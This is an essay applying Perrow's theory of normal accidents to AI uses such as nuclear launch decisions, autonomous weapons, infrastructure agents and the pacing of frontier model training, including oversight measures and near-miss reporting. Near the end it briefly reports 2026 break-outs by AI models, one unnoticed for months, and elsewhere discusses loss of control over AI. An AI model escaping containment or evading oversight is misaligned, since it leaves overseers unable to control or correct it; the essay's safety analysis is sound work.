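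Perrow also objected that the calculation treats all deaths as equivalent. Fifty road deaths across a state over a holiday weekend count the same as fifty deaths in a town of 100 people, although the deaths in the town also destroy a community. Nor does the total show who takes the risk and who gets the benefit. He thought risk assessment too often supported whatever powerful people already wanted to do.

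Perrow also defended the public's way of judging risk as reasonable. In one survey, experts and ordinary people rated 30 activities. They agreed on how familiar, controllable and dreaded each risk was, but disagreed about which activities were riskiest overall. The experts mostly considered expected deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations.

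His criticism is convincing when applied to precise probabilities for events that have never happened. But he could not avoid probabilities altogether. Almost any large technology has a terrible worst case, so he needed some idea of how likely it was to keep dams and chemical plants out of the first category. He also went too far in arguing that society should avoid a technology that people fear mistakenly, because "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears". By that principle, society should avoid a vaccine if a false rumor made people afraid of it.

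### The later record of nuclear power

Perrow expected nuclear accidents worse than Three Mile Island, and they happened at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. American reactors did better than many people feared. In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated at least a 50 percent chance that one of them would have an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005, but none did.

More seriously, Perrow left ordinary pollution out of his comparison because it is not an accident, and he named solar power and "safe coal-fired plants" as sources with no catastrophic potential. Solar power was very expensive in 1984, and coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A country that replaced its reactors with coal would have avoided a small chance of disaster but accepted a larger and steadier number of deaths.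 A fair assessment of an AI system likewise has to count the routine harm done without it, such as the crashes that human drivers cause.

Perrow also thought that no redesign could make a reactor loosely coupled. Engineers can slow some of the ways a reactor responds to a fault, but used fuel keeps producing heat for days after a shutdown, whatever the design. Few uses of AI have a physical obstacle like this, which is a reason to try restrictions before abandoning a use.

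### AI in nuclear launch decisions

By Perrow's criteria, the clearest case for abandonment is an AI system that could order a nuclear launch. It would have as much catastrophic potential as any machine, and the alternative is easy to keep because people already make this decision.

Maas describes how early-warning satellites, airborne bombers and command posts in the American nuclear force were so tightly connected that small technical faults or operator errors could grow into major false alarms. People had to recognize that the warnings were false, and an automatic launch system would remove that final check.

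Supporters of automation can reply that missiles arrive within minutes and might kill the leaders who would order a response. But a country whose submarines would survive the attack can wait before responding. Maas points out that AI may make submarines easier to find, which would make waiting more dangerous. AI could therefore shorten the time people have to decide even if it is kept out of the launch decision. Keeping it out also leaves open whether AI should analyze the warnings, since a president who acts on a false analysis is still making the decision.

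The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024. These are political commitments, and no inspectors check them.

### Autonomous weapons

The catastrophic potential of autonomous weapons varies greatly. A gun that shoots down incoming shells near one base can do only limited damage. Thousands of armed drones with the same software could all make the same mistake, as Scharre warned, and help start a war.

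Alternatives are also more practical in some situations than in others. A person can often approve targets with little delay, but a ship facing many missiles at once may not have time for that. This is a reason to restrict these weapons rather than ban them completely. Governments could allow defensive systems that fire at missiles within a small area, and require human approval for attacks on people.

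Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons since 2014 have produced no treaty, although the UN Secretary-General called for a binding one by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to continue discussions. A US Defense Department directive from 2023 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack.

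### Agents in control of critical infrastructure

The danger of using an AI agent in a power grid or water system depends on what the agent can change. An agent that reads sensor data and suggests repairs belongs in Perrow's third category, as long as staff check its suggestions. An agent that can disconnect a city belongs in the second or the first. Human operators and conventional automation already do this work, so there is an alternative, though it may be slower and more expensive.

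*Book Review* describes an old way to reduce catastrophic potential without preventing accidents. The DuPont family's gunpowder mills on Brandywine Creek had thick stone walls on three sides, and a thin roof and front wall facing the water. When the powder exploded, the debris went into the water instead of the next mill. Similarly, an electricity company could install a separate device that limits how much power an AI agent can cut off at once. The limit would work even if nobody had foreseen why the agent might try to exceed it.

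The European Union's AI Act does not ban the use of AI as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water, or in managing road traffic, but it classes these uses as high-risk. Operators and suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, though these duties have not yet taken effect.

### Training ever stronger models

People disagree most about the catastrophic potential of training stronger models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers. Only loss of control is mainly a matter of accidents. Perrow did not design his criteria for deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a system that works properly.

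Stopping could also do great harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a long halt who could have been saved. But a delay of a few months would do much less harm than a permanent ban, so slowing training is easier to justify than abandoning it.

Experience with current models is an uncertain guide to stronger ones. Perrow raised this problem about nuclear reactors. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as the one that failed. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so they have even less time to learn about each one.

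| Use | Catastrophic potential | Cost of alternatives | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Extreme | Low | Abandon |
| Autonomous weapons | From small to very high | Low, except against fast attacks | Restrict, and abandon some |
| Control of infrastructure | Depends on the agent's permissions | Moderate | Restrict |
| Training stronger models | Disputed, possibly extreme | Very high for a halt, lower for a delay | Restrict |

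The last row is the least certain, because a person's estimate of the danger largely determines the result.

### The calls to pace the frontier

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause in developing new frontier models, the most capable ones. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI proposed an international body the following week, partly to make a slowdown possible when needed.

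The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in late July, and 1,386 employees of AI companies eventually signed it. They were mainly worried that AI would begin to automate AI research, so that capabilities grew faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

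On September 3, five state lawmakers behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further, asking the companies to agree immediately on a pace of development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Nine days later, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

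Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step, and OpenAI said it would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also described three international agreements, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests of models before release; and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

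The two governments whose cooperation matters most, the US and China, were unenthusiastic about a slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and that China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a broad slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. That was roughly what happened, as the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

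No international agreement limits how quickly a company may improve its models, but the US government has already delayed releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures controlled who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

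Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The leading company does benefit from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. That conflict of interest is a good reason to have outsiders set and check the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

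Pacing would give researchers more time to find faults in one model before companies replaced it with the next. That time would be useful only if companies spent it on safety work. Pacing would not make any existing product less complex or more loosely coupled.

### Options short of abandonment

Most uses of AI don't need a ban or a treaty, because the systems' owners can change one or more of the properties that make accidents likely or severe.

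| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slower release | Loosens coupling, because a fault reaches fewer users before someone notices it | Users wait for improvements |
| Human confirmation | Loosens coupling if the person has time and information to object | Staff and delay |
| Spare capacity | Loosens coupling by leaving another way to do the work | Equipment and staff that are usually idle |
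| Several suppliers | Reduces common-mode failures | Higher prices, more testing and more connections |
| No AI in some functions | Reduces catastrophic potential, and often complexity | The benefits AI would have brought there |

Human confirmation is practical only for a small share of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a proper check takes one minute. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, or the daily work of about 21 full-time employees. If only 2 percent of the actions are hard to reverse, one person could check those in less than four hours. If the company asked that person to check all 10,000, they would approve actions without properly checking them.

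Spare capacity is probably the best protection for infrastructure, because it works whatever caused the failure. But a manual backup works only if people still know how to use it, so a water company would have to run its pumps by hand from time to time. Managers looking for savings will always be tempted to cut these practice runs.

Using models from several suppliers adds less reliability than it appears to, because models from different companies share many mistakes. A mixture of AI, fixed rules and people is likely to provide more independent checks than three language models. Each added safeguard can also introduce new faults. Perrow cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

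Keeping AI out of a function is the only measure in the table that protects against unforeseen faults in the AI itself. It also gives up any benefit AI would bring to that function, so it makes most sense where the function is small and the possible harm is very large, as in a nuclear launch.

### The value of small accidents

Opponents of restriction argue that society learns to handle a technology by using it. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says flying has become so safe partly because investigators learn from each crash. The Foundation for American Innovation wants governments to build up their ability to respond to AI accidents, and warns that banning whole categories of experiments could stifle progress without making anyone safer. It adds that Perrow did not consider that a society might prefer an occasional accident to an expensive redesign,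 but he created his third category partly for such cases.

The foundation's history shows how slowly people learn. The first computer emergency response team, announced five weeks after the Morris worm of 1988, had four part-time workers. A broad international network took until about 2005 to form. The foundation says we will not have that much time with AI. That is at least as good an argument for slowing down as for accepting more accidents.

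People can also learn the wrong lesson from near misses. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, pieces of insulation had hit shuttles several times without destroying one. Managers took this as a sign of safety, but *Book Review* points out that they could conclude from so few cases only that the risk was probably below one in five.

If Maas is right that operators may not recognize near misses in opaque systems, "we may not get many warning shots". A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If small accidents are r times as common as disasters, and people recognize a share v of them, the chance of recognizing at least one before the first disaster is

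rv ÷ (1 + rv)

If small and large accidents both happen at random and at steady rates, and small ones are 20 times as common, the chance of a warning before a large one is 95 percent when people recognize every small accident. The chance falls to 67 percent if they recognize one in ten, and to 29 percent if they recognize one in 50. For the warning to help, somebody also has to act on it.

The 2026 break-outs provide evidence both for and against slowing or abandoning some uses of AI. They did limited damage, and they led several companies to search their records and tighten their tests. But one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after seeing warning signs.

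*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to argue that some severe incidents will happen and that pre-release audits may miss them. Better reporting would raise v. Existing catalogs of AI incidents depend largely on the press, which seldom hears about near misses. Aviation has a voluntary, confidential system that does not punish people for reporting them, and AI companies could copy it. Such a system would work only for near misses that somebody recognizes, so the argument for learning from accidents is much stronger for an agent whose actions are all logged and reversible than for one whose mistakes look like ordinary decisions.

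### Rivals who may not stop

Bianchi and colleagues wrote that abandoning AI is not an option, and the usual reason for thinking so is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice, but only if someone could reliably detect cheating.

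The same problem arises between countries. Some Chinese commentators see the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That may be true if the gap between countries is large, but it is much harder to believe if a rival is only a few months behind.

Perrow faced this argument about competition in the 1980s, when American companies wanted looser safety rules so that they could beat Japan in genetic engineering. He replied that the public would get the same benefits whichever country sold the products. His reply is a good one for medicines and office software, but it fails for weapons because a country can't rely on a rival it fears to supply its defenses.

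Some restrictions on AI work even if rivals don't adopt them. A country that keeps AI out of its nuclear launch decisions protects itself from its own false alarms, and an electricity company that limits what its AI agents can switch off makes its customers safer. But a company that trains its models more slowly is still exposed to its rivals' models, so a slowdown in training depends on a verifiable agreement.
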